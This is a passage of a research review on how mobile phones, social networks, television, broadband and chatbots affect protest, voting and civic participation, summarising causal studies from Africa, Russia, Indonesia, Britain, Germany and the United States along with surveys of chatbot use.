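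Phone companies build first in cities, which have more protests anyway, so Manacorda and Tesei used lightning as an instrument for coverage. Lightning slows the spread of coverage because it damages antennas, surge protection is expensive, and unreliable service puts customers off. In grid cells with one standard deviation more lightning, coverage grew more slowly by about 0.25 percentage points a year, or 3.75 points over the fifteen years.

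Mobile phone coverage in Africa had no detectable effect on protest on average. The continent's economies grew by 4.9% a year in this period, and coverage increased protest only when growth was poor. When growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests rose by 23% more in fully covered areas than in uncovered ones, according to a database that software compiles from news reports. The difference was about 8% in two smaller databases that researchers compile by hand. The effect was larger in autocracies, in populous areas and where the government controlled the traditional media.

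Before Africa had mobile phones, lightning did not predict how protest responded to economic growth. However, places with frequent lightning might react differently to recessions for other reasons, such as how people there earn a living. When Manacorda and Tesei let the response to growth vary with local population, rainfall, temperature and night-time light, the estimates stayed large but were statistically significant in only one of the three databases.

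Phones might also make protests easier to report, but two findings suggest that this does not fully explain the rise in recorded protests. The number of protesters rose too, whereas better reporting of small events would have lowered it. People's own accounts of whether they had protested also followed the same pattern.

Internet access cannot explain the results, because fewer than 2% of Africans were within reach of a 3G signal, the first kind fast enough for much of the web. Calls and text messages were enough to produce these results. Before the 2008 riots over prices in Mozambique, text messages calling for a strike circulated for several days, and the government later suspended the service.

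Manacorda and Tesei used the Afrobarometer, a survey of public attitudes, in 27 countries to separate phones' effect on information from their effect on coordination. When growth fell, phone users were more likely than others to believe that the national economy had got much worse and to distrust the president, even though they were no more likely to be out of work. This is what we would expect if phones spread news of grievances.

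People were also more likely to protest when others in their area did. If the share of people protesting in an area rose by 10 points, a person without a phone became about 6.5 points more likely to protest, and a person with one about 10 points more likely. This difference is not statistically significant. The figures are too large to take literally, because they imply that if everyone had a phone, any small rise in protest would keep growing until everyone was protesting. Manacorda and Tesei attribute about half of the effect of phones to information and half to coordination, based on a rough calculation. The survey analysis doesn't use lightning to correct for who had phones, so this split is much less certain than the finding about recessions.

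### A founder's classmates in Russia

Russia's protests of December 2011, over fraud in that month's parliamentary election, can be used to test the effect of a social network specifically. Pavel Durov launched VKontakte (VK) in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. At first he invited students from the university's online forum and approved each account himself. Those students brought in friends and relatives in their home towns, and VK grew faster there for years.

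Enikolopov and colleagues therefore predicted the number of VK users in each of 625 cities from the number of students the city had sent to the university in Durov's five-year cohort. They controlled for the numbers sent in the cohorts before and after. A city with strong links to the university would have sent students in every cohort, so the comparison relies on chance variation in when students went. In the original article, 10% more VK users raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend after the election by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. Cities' VK use in 2011 did not predict their protests or votes from before the network existed.

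In 2023, the three economists published an *Online Corrigendum* because wrong coordinates for 58 cities had distorted two control variables, the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the instrument hardly predicted VK use, and its F-statistic fell from about 11 to 0.7. They attributed this to the almost perfect correlation between the two corrected distances and replaced them with driving distances, which raised the F-statistic to 14. With this preferred correction, they estimated that 10% more VK users raised the probability of a protest by about 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 11.6) and the number of protesters by about 18% (roughly 1% to 50%).

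The corrigendum's explanation for the weak instrument is open to doubt. When two controls are nearly identical, their separate effects are hard to estimate, but this does not by itself weaken the instrument. In the corrected regression, the distances to Saint Petersburg and Moscow both strongly predict VK use, with opposite signs, which means that VK had more users in cities closer to Saint Petersburg relative to Moscow. The instrument may have been picking up some of that geography. The corrigendum shows that adding random noise to one of the distances restores the instrument, but this would happen under either explanation, because the noise also blurs the geographical information.

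The direct link between student cohorts and protest held after the correction. Cities that had sent more students in Durov's years had more protests, while cities that had sent more in other years did not. The evidence that this link ran through the number of VK users is weaker. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the same regression without the instrument gives about half a point for 10% more users, an eighth of the instrumented figure. The number of cities with protests is unclear too. The article gives 133, but the average in the corrigendum's data implies about 84.

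The evidence suggests that VK increased protest by helping people coordinate rather than by turning them against the government. Support for the ruling party was higher where VK was popular, and political posts on VK were on average neutral or favourable to the government. Activists set up a VK group for almost every city that had a protest, and members used these groups to exchange practical details, as Enikolopov and colleagues describe in a later summary. VK's effect was larger in big cities, where people find it harder to coordinate without help, and it appeared only above a certain level of use, as in the example of the 200 marchers.

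For a given total number of users, cities where users were more evenly divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, although this effect was statistically significant only in larger cities. Users of both networks discussed the electoral fraud, so the division should not have kept anyone from learning about it, but it did prevent people on one network from organising with people on the other.

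The Russian government did not expect the protests and had no time to prepare. Other governments have learned to interfere with how protesters coordinate. King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors removed posts about collective action but tolerated criticism of the state. Enikolopov and colleagues therefore warn that their result may not hold where a government is prepared.

### Facebook's arrival in new languages

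Facebook opened to the world in English in September 2006 and had added 62 other versions by 2011. Fergusson and Molina, in *Facebook Causes Protests*, used these releases to measure the network's effect in 240 countries and territories between 2000 and 2015. For each country $c$ and month $t$ they calculated the share of people who could use Facebook in their first language:

$$\text{Speakers}_{ct} = \sum_l F_{lt}\, s_{cl}$$

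where $F_{lt}$ equals 1 once Facebook exists in language $l$, and $s_{cl}$ is the share of the population whose first language is $l$. In Canada the figure was 59.6% when Facebook opened in English, 61.4% after the Spanish version and 83% after the French one. A French version presumably owes little to politics in Ivory Coast, so its release there comes close to an accident of timing. In one African survey, having Facebook in their own language made people 11 points more likely to use Facebook or Twitter, compared with an average of 21%.

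Protests increased after Facebook was released in new languages. Fergusson and Molina estimate that the world would have had 14% to 26% fewer protests in those years without Facebook. In surveys, people whose language had a Facebook version were about 10% more likely to say that they had taken part in a protest. Protests had not been rising beforehand in the countries that gained a version, and more protest in a country did not lead Facebook to translate faster.

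The estimate of 14% to 26% is less certain than the finding that protest rose. It comes from a regression with country and time effects, and the effect of a Facebook release grew for about two and a half years before levelling off. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille showed that this kind of growth can bias such regressions, and in their example the bias was downwards. The estimate also extrapolates to a world without Facebook, although the data only allow comparisons between places that got it earlier and places that got it later.

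The surveys again suggest that Facebook increased protest mainly by helping people coordinate. Access to Facebook did not change people's opinions of their government, local institutions or democracy, although it should have if the network had mainly spread news of grievances. It did make people about 10% more likely to say they felt free to speak their minds, join political organisations and vote. Fergusson and Molina suggest that having an outlet for opinions and an audience of friends encourages people to act. The effect on protest was smaller around elections, when parties and other groups already do the organising.

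On average, the additional protests did not lead to regime change, more democracy or better government. One reason may be that in the least democratic places the network also helped people to mobilise against the opposition. Violent conflict fell, perhaps because protest gave people another way to express discontent, or because publicity deterred violence.

Online networks also matter in established democracies. Flückiger and Ludwig (2025) found in *The Structure of Online Social Networks and Social Movements* that Facebook helped the Black Lives Matter protests spread from place to place in the United States. Their question differs from Fergusson and Molina's, because evidence that a movement spread through online connections does not show that fewer people would have protested without them.

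### Mobile internet and trust in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) matched the spread of 3G networks to surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Fast mobile internet reduced approval of the government, but only in countries that did not censor the internet. The fall was larger where the government censored traditional media and people therefore had more to learn online.

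What people learned through mobile internet seems to have been at least partly true. When real corruption was exposed, including in the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G. In the few countries with the least corruption, mobile internet raised approval of the government instead. This is the best evidence that a new medium can spread information about grievances, and the effect did not require users to organise anything.

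These findings seem to conflict with those on VK and Facebook, which left support for the government unchanged or higher, probably because the studies measured different things. A 3G signal gives access to the whole internet, including news sites and leaked documents, whereas VK in 2011 carried mostly neutral or friendly posts about the government. If this explanation is right, the open web mainly gives people grievances, while social networks mainly help them act on those grievances. The samples also differ, since the VK study covers Russia at one moment and the 3G study averages over more than a hundred countries.

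In Europe, the loss of confidence affected elections. Guriev and colleagues found that as 3G spread, governing parties lost votes and anti-establishment populist parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not benefit. Voters who were simply tired of the government could have chosen any opposition party, so mobile internet seems to have helped populists in particular. The economist Dante Donati found in *Mobile Internet access and political outcomes* (2023) that South Africa's governing party also lost votes as mobile internet spread.

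### Friends' faces on election day

The clearest evidence that an online network can raise turnout comes from *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), which describes an experiment Facebook ran on 2 November 2010, the day of the American midterm elections. About 60 million adult users saw a message at the top of their news feed encouraging them to vote. It included a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 600,000 others saw the same message without the pictures of friends, and a similar number saw no message.

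The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to measure the effect. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people whose message showed the faces of friends who had voted than among people who saw no message. The message without faces had no effect, though it gave the same reminder, polling place link and count of people who had voted.

Close friends of people who saw the message were also more likely to vote, but more distant Facebook friends were not. The message produced an estimated 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. The indirect total is less certain because it adds up very small effects over a huge number of friendships and depends on how one identifies close friends from Facebook activity.

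An effect of 0.39 points is small compared with the losses that Gentzkow attributed to television and Falck and colleagues attributed to broadband. But it came from one message on one day, while the rollout studies measured years of changed habits. A social network can draw people's attention away from local politics all year and still bring some of them to the polls with a well-timed message.

### What turnout leaves out

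Fergusson and Molina looked for effects of Facebook on voting, petitions, membership of organisations and contact with politicians, and found none comparable to the increase in protest. A researcher with only election returns would therefore have missed its effect on civic participation. Turnout can also fall while people stay interested in politics, as it did for a time in Italy.

Total participation can also stay steady while the people taking part change, as when a hundred older people stop voting and a hundred younger ones start. Protest counts have the opposite weakness because they record unusual events that involve few people. About 12% of Afrobarometer respondents said they had protested in the previous year, so a medium could double that share without changing most people's habits. Assessing a new medium requires both kinds of measure and some evidence of whether governments respond.

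The effects also differ in whether they require other people to use the medium. Someone reading alone can learn of corruption, and television or a search engine can supply that news as well as a social network can. Arranging a march requires other users, preferably on the same network, as the Russian cities with users divided between networks suggest. The increase in turnout in Facebook's experiment depended on friends whom the user recognised.

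Effects that depend on other people grow with the number of users, so researchers cannot measure them by changing one person's access, as the deactivation experiments do. Comparisons between whole cities or language groups capture them better, and would also be the right test for a chatbot that put its users in touch with one another. A chatbot that talks to each user separately could explain a grievance or give the address of a polling place, but that kind of help did not raise turnout in Facebook's experiment.

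## Clubs, volunteering and neighbourhood groups

Far more people belong to a club or a parents' committee than ever join a protest, and the best-known argument about media and civic life is about these memberships. In the 1990s, the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that Americans had withdrawn from associations and that television was a main reason. He called this a decline in social capital, the networks, norms and trust that help people act together.

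In *The Strange Disappearance of Civic America*, an article for The American Prospect, Putnam used diaries in which Americans recorded everything they did in a day. Between 1965 and 1985, the time they gave to clubs and organisations fell by roughly half, and informal socialising by perhaps a quarter. Parent-teacher associations, the Red Cross, labour unions and many other bodies lost 25% to 50% of their members over two or three decades. More recently, at a symposium that Fortune (2025) reported on, Putnam said that bowling leagues had shrunk by roughly 95% in half a century.

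In *Bowling Alone* (2000), Putnam made rough guesses about the causes of the decline. He attributed about 10% to pressures of time and money, especially in families where both parents work, another 10% to suburbs and commuting, and about 25% to electronic entertainment, above all television. He attributed up to half to generational change, as a generation of keen joiners died and less active children and grandchildren took their place. The last two shares overlap because the later generations grew up with television, and Putnam put the overlap at 10% to 15% of the decline.

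The decline Putnam describes began in the 1960s, after most American households had already bought a television. The delay could mean that television mainly affected people who grew up with it, or that something else caused the decline. A critical reply in The American Prospect (2001) disputed the decline itself, arguing that better measures would make it look less striking and that a closer look at television and recent history would not prove that television caused it.

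### Three towns in British Columbia

Olken points out that Putnam acknowledged how little causal evidence there was and relied on a single study to establish the link. In that study, the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues studied three isolated Canadian towns, which they called Notel, Unitel and Multitel. Notel, in a valley with poor reception, had no television until 1973. Unitel received one channel and Multitel several. The researchers surveyed all three towns shortly before Notel got television and again two years later.

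At first, people in Notel went to a greater variety of club and other meetings than people in the other two towns. Two years later their attendance had fallen significantly, while attendance in Unitel and Multitel had not changed. This is a difference-in-differences comparison, but only one town got television during the study. If Notel's largest employer had laid people off or its community hall had closed in those two years, attendance could have fallen in the same way. Interviewing more residents would not have solved this, because they all lived through the same local events.

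Applying Gentzkow's method to American clubs would in principle give better evidence, but, as Olken explains, detailed records of who joined which groups in the 1950s are scarce, so studies of television's American rollout have looked at voting and schooling instead. The strongest evidence on television and associations therefore comes from Indonesia.

### Television in Indonesian villages

Olken's main comparison uses the differences in reception that mountains created between villages in the same district of Java. Villagers with better reception took part in fewer groups:

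| Outcome | Average | Change for each extra channel |
|---|---|---|
| Television and radio per person | 180 minutes a day | +14 minutes |
| Groups in the village | 179 | −7% |
| Meetings attended per adult in three months, from hamlet heads' reports | 11 | −11% |
| Kinds of activity per adult in three months, from adults' own reports | 4.3 | −4% |
| Times an adult took part in three months, from adults' own reports | 23 | −4% (not distinguishable from zero) |
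| Adults who trust people in their village | 52% | −5 points |

The losses were concentrated in non-religious groups. The largest effect was on groups connected with village government, such as neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer teams that maintain public works. Women's groups and health groups seemed unaffected. The number of groups that ran a savings club, in which members pay into a pot and take turns to receive it, fell by 14%. The average contribution did not change, so villagers saved less through these clubs overall.

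Visits between friends and neighbours also fell, if anything, though this result was not significant in every version of the analysis. Villagers therefore did not simply replace formal groups with socialising at home. The decline was strongest in visits to and from households without a television, perhaps because families that had one preferred to stay at home.

Lack of time cannot fully explain these results. Fourteen extra minutes of viewing and listening a day adds up to about 21 hours over three months, and the average adult went to about one fewer group meeting in those three months. Most of the extra time must have replaced something else, or overlapped with it, since people can listen to the radio while they work. The fall in trust suggests that broadcasts changed people's attitudes as well as how they spent their time.

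The Java comparison looks at a single moment, so Olken checked it against national surveys from before and after private television spread. Each extra channel reduced the share of people who had taken part in any of six kinds of group in the previous three months by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 54%. Participation in religious groups, youth groups and mutual burial societies fell. Each extra channel also slightly reduced the number of types of organisation in a village. But over the same period, the average village went from having 2.8 of the four types counted to 3.2, so television seems to have slowed the growth in organisations rather than reversed it.

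When Olken used only the variation in reception that came from terrain, the estimated fall in participation grew to 8 percentage points per channel. That implies a 40-point fall in a village that went from one channel to six, which is hard to believe because little more than half of the people surveyed took part in anything. With this method, Olken also found no detectable effect on the number of types of organisation.

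The national data on reception are also weaker because village heads reported whether a station could reach the village, whereas the Java survey asked households whether they could receive it clearly enough to watch. When Olken used the village heads' answers in the Java analysis, the effects on viewing time and on the number of groups both disappeared. He suggests that the household question measures usable reception better. This is plausible, but it leaves the national results less secure than the Java ones.

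### Fewer meetings, the same roads

The Indonesian villages that lost groups did not manage their road money worse, although fewer people came to the road meetings. This does not fit Putnam's argument, in his earlier work on Italy, that places with more associations are better governed.

The fall in attendance came mainly from village officials, project staff and informal leaders, whose numbers dropped by about 5% for each extra channel. Attendance by ordinary residents hardly changed. On average, villages claimed to have spent about a quarter more than the engineers thought the roads had cost. In several versions of the analysis, this gap was 3 or 4 percentage points smaller for each extra channel, though that result was sensitive to changes in the sample.

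An experiment in the same villages supports the finding. Olken had sent extra invitations to the accountability meetings in randomly chosen villages, which raised attendance but did not significantly reduce the missing money. Since neither higher nor lower attendance changed control over the budget, anyone who claims that a new medium damages democratic capacity needs evidence on what governments do as well as on who turns up.

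However, the roads test only a narrow part of a village's capacity. A few attentive people can check a budget, so a meeting may still be useful if fewer people attend. Maintaining a drain or a path with volunteer labour takes many people, and this was among the activities that declined most where reception was better. A loss of participation could therefore leave oversight intact but still reduce what a village can do for itself.

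### Broadband and volunteering in Germany

In Germany, broadband did not reduce civic engagement overall. In *Surfing Alone?*, Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann (2014) used an annual survey of the same households on how often people volunteer, take part in local politics, see friends and go out. They compared how the answers of about 11,000 adults changed between 2001, when hardly anyone had broadband, and 2008, when half of them did.

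People who got broadband increased their volunteering by 0.075 standard deviations relative to those who did not, and went to more plays, concerts and films. Their participation in political parties and civic initiatives did not change detectably. Socialising with friends and relatives fell by 0.040 standard deviations, a drop significant only at the 10% level. An index of all the measures rose by 0.041.

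This method removes fixed differences between people, such as being outgoing, but not changes that happen at the same time. Someone who moves to a new town might subscribe to broadband and join a choir in the same month. Bauernschuster and colleagues therefore used the OPAL fibre network, which was incompatible with DSL and later kept parts of East Germany from getting it. East Germans in OPAL areas were 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband in 2008, and their index of social participation fell by 0.11 standard deviations relative to people elsewhere.

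Dividing one figure by the other implies that broadband raised a person's participation by about 1.3 standard deviations. That is nearly twice the gap on the same index between university graduates and people with the least schooling, so it cannot be taken literally. The instrument's F-statistic is about 6, below the usual threshold of 10. People in OPAL areas were also more interested in politics before broadband arrived, so some of their later relative decline in interest may have been that gap closing.

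The more useful result is the lower limit, which rules out a loss of more than 0.16 standard deviations at the 95% level. Deutsche Telekom, which sold most of the broadband in question, supplied the network data and part of the funding. The study is good evidence against a large fall in German civic life, but only weak evidence for a rise.

### Parties and charities in Britain

British volunteers and party members did withdraw. In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, Andrea Geraci, Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Reggiani and Fabio Sabatini followed about 20,000 people in household surveys from the 1990s to 2017. As in Germany, a longer telephone wire meant a slower connection, so they compared how participation changed after 2005, when broadband took off, for people near an exchange and people farther away. They controlled for each person's fixed traits and let every neighbourhood of about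 6,000 households follow its own trend.

The table shows the effect of living 1.8 kilometres (one standard deviation) closer to the exchange. Taking part means being a member or joining in the organisation's activities.

| Type of organisation | Share taking part | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 28.2% | −1.3 | −4.7% |
| Political parties | 2.8% | −0.6 | −19% |
| Trade unions | 15.4% | −0.5 (significant at 10%) | −3.6% |
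| Voluntary service groups | 5.2% | −0.5 | −10% |
| Professional associations | 7.8% | −0.3 (not significant) | −3% |
| Environmental groups | 3.4% | −0.1 (not significant) | −4% |
| Scouts and guides | 1.9% | −0.2 (not significant) | −9% |

The fall for parties looks large in relative terms because so few people belong to one. The economists estimate that British organisations lost about 450,000 participants in total because of the faster connections that came with living near an exchange. Distance from the exchange did not predict any change in participation before 2005. The loss for parties persisted after 2010, but the loss for voluntary groups was no longer detectable.

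Living 1.8 kilometres closer raised the chance of reporting broadband at home by only about 0.9 points, less than the 1.3-point fall in participation. Newly connected households therefore cannot account for the whole fall, even if every one of them gave up its clubs. Most of the effect would have to come from people whose existing connection was faster, or from groups that folded when some members left. Geraci and colleagues note that many people did not know whether their connection counted as broadband, so the survey answers probably understate the effect of distance on broadband take-up. Distance may also reflect something else about where people live.

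### Why friends and committees might differ

Faster internet did not change how often British people met friends or talked to neighbours, at least up to 2008, when the survey questions about this ended. Broadband in Britain seems to have weakened what Putnam calls bridging social capital, the ties between people from different backgrounds, but not bonding social capital, the ties between people who already know each other well.

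Geraci and colleagues suggest that people protect the activities they value most for themselves. People see friends because they enjoy it, and email or a social network makes it easier to arrange. Doing a political party's accounts mainly benefits other people, and it takes up an evening that could be spent watching a film. Someone who is only just willing to volunteer may stay at home if evenings there become slightly more enjoyable.

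The reverse happened in Germany, where people volunteered more and socialised slightly less. In Indonesia, both visits and participation in formal groups declined. Geraci and colleagues attribute the difference between Britain and Germany to how civically active people were before broadband and how they used it. Germans already took part in more civic activity, and in 2005 they were more likely than British users to go online for public affairs, learning and keeping in touch. British users did more shopping, gaming and other private entertainment online. This fits the pattern for turnout, where the effect of a medium depended on its content and on what it replaced. But the explanation rests on comparing two countries, and the two studies used different questions and designs.

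### Chatbots as company

Chatbots could affect these ties because some people use them as companions and many more ask them for help they might otherwise have sought from another person. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. About 77% concerned practical guidance, finding information or writing.

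Trials that introduced people to chatbots found little harm on average. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting daily with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial of 183 people found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Users who wanted more connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

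*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers assigned people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so it may be that lonely people chatted more.

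*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users over time and found a similar pattern. People who socialised more with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The analysis accounted for earlier chatbot use and well-being, but a third factor, such as a divorce or a new job in another city, could still explain both findings.

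The best evidence comes from an experiment in which people gave up chatbots. Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and other practical tasks. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

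Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. In-person interactions increased in frequency by 0.18 standard deviations, and people felt more supported by others. Time spent socializing rose by 0.13 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant on average, although the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Working time did not change. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and reported using AI less.

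In written answers, about 8% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks said they had turned to friends, family or colleagues with questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Another 19% described seeking out more contact or staying longer in conversations, while 42% noticed little or no change. Loneliness fell most among people with the oldest accounts, and the drop did not vary with minutes of daily use. This might mean the habit of asking other people fades over years, but people who signed up early may differ in other ways.

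The participants knew what they had given up and reported all the social outcomes themselves, so some may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, which had earned much less. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they adjusted for this difference in dropout.

The results may differ from the Replika trial's because that trial added a companion for three weeks, which does not replace anybody in particular, and new users do not yet depend on it. When people lose an assistant they have consulted for years, they go back to asking other people many small questions. If people also hear about a choir or a residents' meeting when they casually ask each other for help, then asking less often could eventually reduce membership, but no trial has tested whether it does.

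### Nobody has measured membership

None of these chatbot trials reports whether people joined or left clubs, unions or voluntary groups. Zhao and colleagues asked about loneliness, social support, contact with others and work. Two weeks is probably too short for membership to change anyway, since many people pay dues once a year and leave by not renewing.

The trials are also too small. The British study found a fall of 1.3 points in taking part in any organisation, where the standard deviation is 45 points, so the effect is $d = 1.3/45 \approx 0.029$ standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ at the 5% level, a trial with two equal groups needs about

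$$n \approx \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx 38{,}000$$

people in total. It could manage with fewer if the researchers also knew each person's earlier memberships. Zhao and colleagues designed their trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, about ten times as large.

Even a trial of 38,000 people spread across a country would miss the loss of whole groups, which was the effect that mattered in Java. If a residents' association needs 20 active members and has 22, losing three may close it for the other 19, whether or not they use chatbots. As with protest, researchers would have to compare whole places to capture this. Household surveys like the British one could at least show whether people leave groups after they start using chatbots heavily, if the surveys covered both group membership and chatbot use.

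## Political uses of chatbots and the sources they replace

The effect of television and broadband on turnout seems to have depended on how much time people spent on them, how much political content they carried and which older sources they replaced. Researchers can already estimate the time and political content for chatbots. They know much less about which sources people give up, partly because most Americans now come across AI in search results, where it can replace a visit to a news site without taking extra time.

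### Adoption and minutes of use

About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and about a quarter used them every day. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. Among people who did not use chatbots, 21% thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If all of them did, the share of adults using chatbots would rise by about 10 percentage points.

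Older Americans vote at higher rates than younger ones but use chatbots less. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026), 34% of people aged 30 to 49 used them every day, compared with 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 7% of those 65 and older.

Pollsters disagree about the level of use. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Pew put daily use at 24% in February, three times Edelman's March figure, so the two polls were probably not measuring the same thing. The rise within Edelman's series is better evidence than either poll's estimate of the level.

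Less is known about minutes of use. OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The company released the figure while it was under scrutiny over risks to young users, and it covers neither adults nor other chatbots. It is still far below the four and a half hours a day that the average American household with a television watched in 1950. British adults also spend four and a half hours a day online, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025).

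The gap could narrow quickly. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, projected that the world's total time on generative AI apps would more than double in a year. If each user's time doubled every year, 15 minutes would become four and a half hours in a little over four years. But some of the growth in total time comes from new users, so each person's use is probably growing more slowly.

### Politics in 4.3 million conversations

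Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much of this use is political in 4.30 million conversations between 2023 and 2025. Zu used two language models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to identify user messages that concerned government or public power, and counted a conversation as political if it contained at least one. This definition includes elections and wars, but also requests for help with a benefits form or a complaint to a public agency.

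| Collection | Where the conversations came from | Conversations | Share with politics | Share of political conversations in which the user took a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | A public ChatGPT service whose users agreed to release their data | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | A site for comparing models | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat | Links that users made public | 129,337 | 18.7% | 27.8% |

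Across all three collections, 3.9% of conversations included political content. The true share is probably a little lower. When people checked a sample of 3,000 messages, they disagreed with 23% of the model's political labels, while the model missed 8% of the messages they considered political.

Users wanted information or an explanation in 64.7% of political messages, help with writing in 13.0% and help with a document in 11.8%. They gave an opinion or argued in 9.4%. Mobilisation, party organising and direct help with public agencies or the law together made up just over 1%. People therefore rarely used chatbots for coordination, which seems to be the main way VKontakte and Facebook increased protest.

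In WildChat, only 4.8% of political conversations were about elections and voting, or about one in 630 of all conversations. Policy and legislation made up 18.7% of political conversations, as did government services.

Zu compares these shares with Meta's estimates that politics made up about 6% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds in 2020, and less than 3% in a later update. The shares are similar, but Facebook shows political posts to people who did not ask for them, while chatbot users usually have to bring up politics themselves. The young Americans who learned about politics by following non-political video creators would probably not have done so from a chatbot. In this respect chatbots resemble cable television, which let people with little interest in politics avoid it.

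### After the 2024 result

Zu also compared American conversations in WildChat just before and just after the Associated Press called the presidential election for Donald Trump on 6 November 2024. This method, known as a regression discontinuity in time, assumes that nothing else changed abruptly at that moment. He used conversations in other countries as a comparison.

After the call, Americans' political conversations were more likely to include an opinion, and the opinions were more emotional and more extreme. Conversations elsewhere did not change this way. The result had much less effect on how often Americans brought up politics, and the size of that effect depended on how Zu counted political messages.

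Two things weaken this comparison. Votes had been coming in for hours before the call, so many users already had a good idea of who would win. The people who discussed politics with a chatbot the next morning may also have differed from those who did so the day before. If so, the change would reflect who was talking rather than anyone becoming more opinionated.

### Why public chat logs are not a sample of voters

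People are in Zu's data for reasons that have little to do with voting. WildChat's users had agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote, which would discourage someone from asking about their own immigration case. LMSYS-Chat's users came to a site for testing models, and all their conversations date from April to August 2023. ShareChat contains only conversations that someone chose to share, which probably explains why it has the most politics and the most opinions.

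The logs also count conversations rather than people, so one person with a hundred conversations counts as much as a hundred people with one each. Only WildChat includes a location, and that is approximate. None of the three collections records whether a user was registered to vote. Zu warns against treating the percentages as estimates for the population.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* gives a better idea of what Americans ask because it uses a panel of known participants. For the report, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8% of the adults' 3.4 million conversations, compared with the 2.3% that Zu found for North America in WildChat. In the panel's conversations on these subjects, people asked about their own taxes, benefits, papers or legal problems 53% of the time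 and about society at large 43% of the time.

The Rutgers totals come to about 52 conversations per adult over the year. About four of these touched on politics, government or law, and fewer than two concerned public affairs. More than half of the panel had no political conversations. Panel members volunteered, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT users, let alone voters. Still, the figures suggest that ChatGPT was a very small source of political information for most of its users in the year before the midterms.

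### News and the 2026 midterms

Surveys can cover the whole adult population, including people who never use chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% did so rarely and 65% never did. Only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news.

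Estimates for the November 2026 midterm elections vary much more. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. Earlier in the year, the polling firm Change Research asked registered voters about their plans, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), and another firm, Verasight, published *Views on AI in elections* (2026). *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP, 2026), cites a much higher figure from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

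| Pollster | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% of adults |
| Change Research, May | Planning to seek election information from chatbots | 15% of registered voters |
| National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center | Having used AI for election information | 40% of adults |
| Verasight, spring | Ever using chatbots to learn about politics | At most 44% of adults |

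The survey questions differ enough to explain much of the range. Verasight would count somebody who once asked ChatGPT what a filibuster is, but Pew would not. Pew's figure is the most relevant to a turnout forecast because it concerns this election and comes from the last weeks of the campaign.

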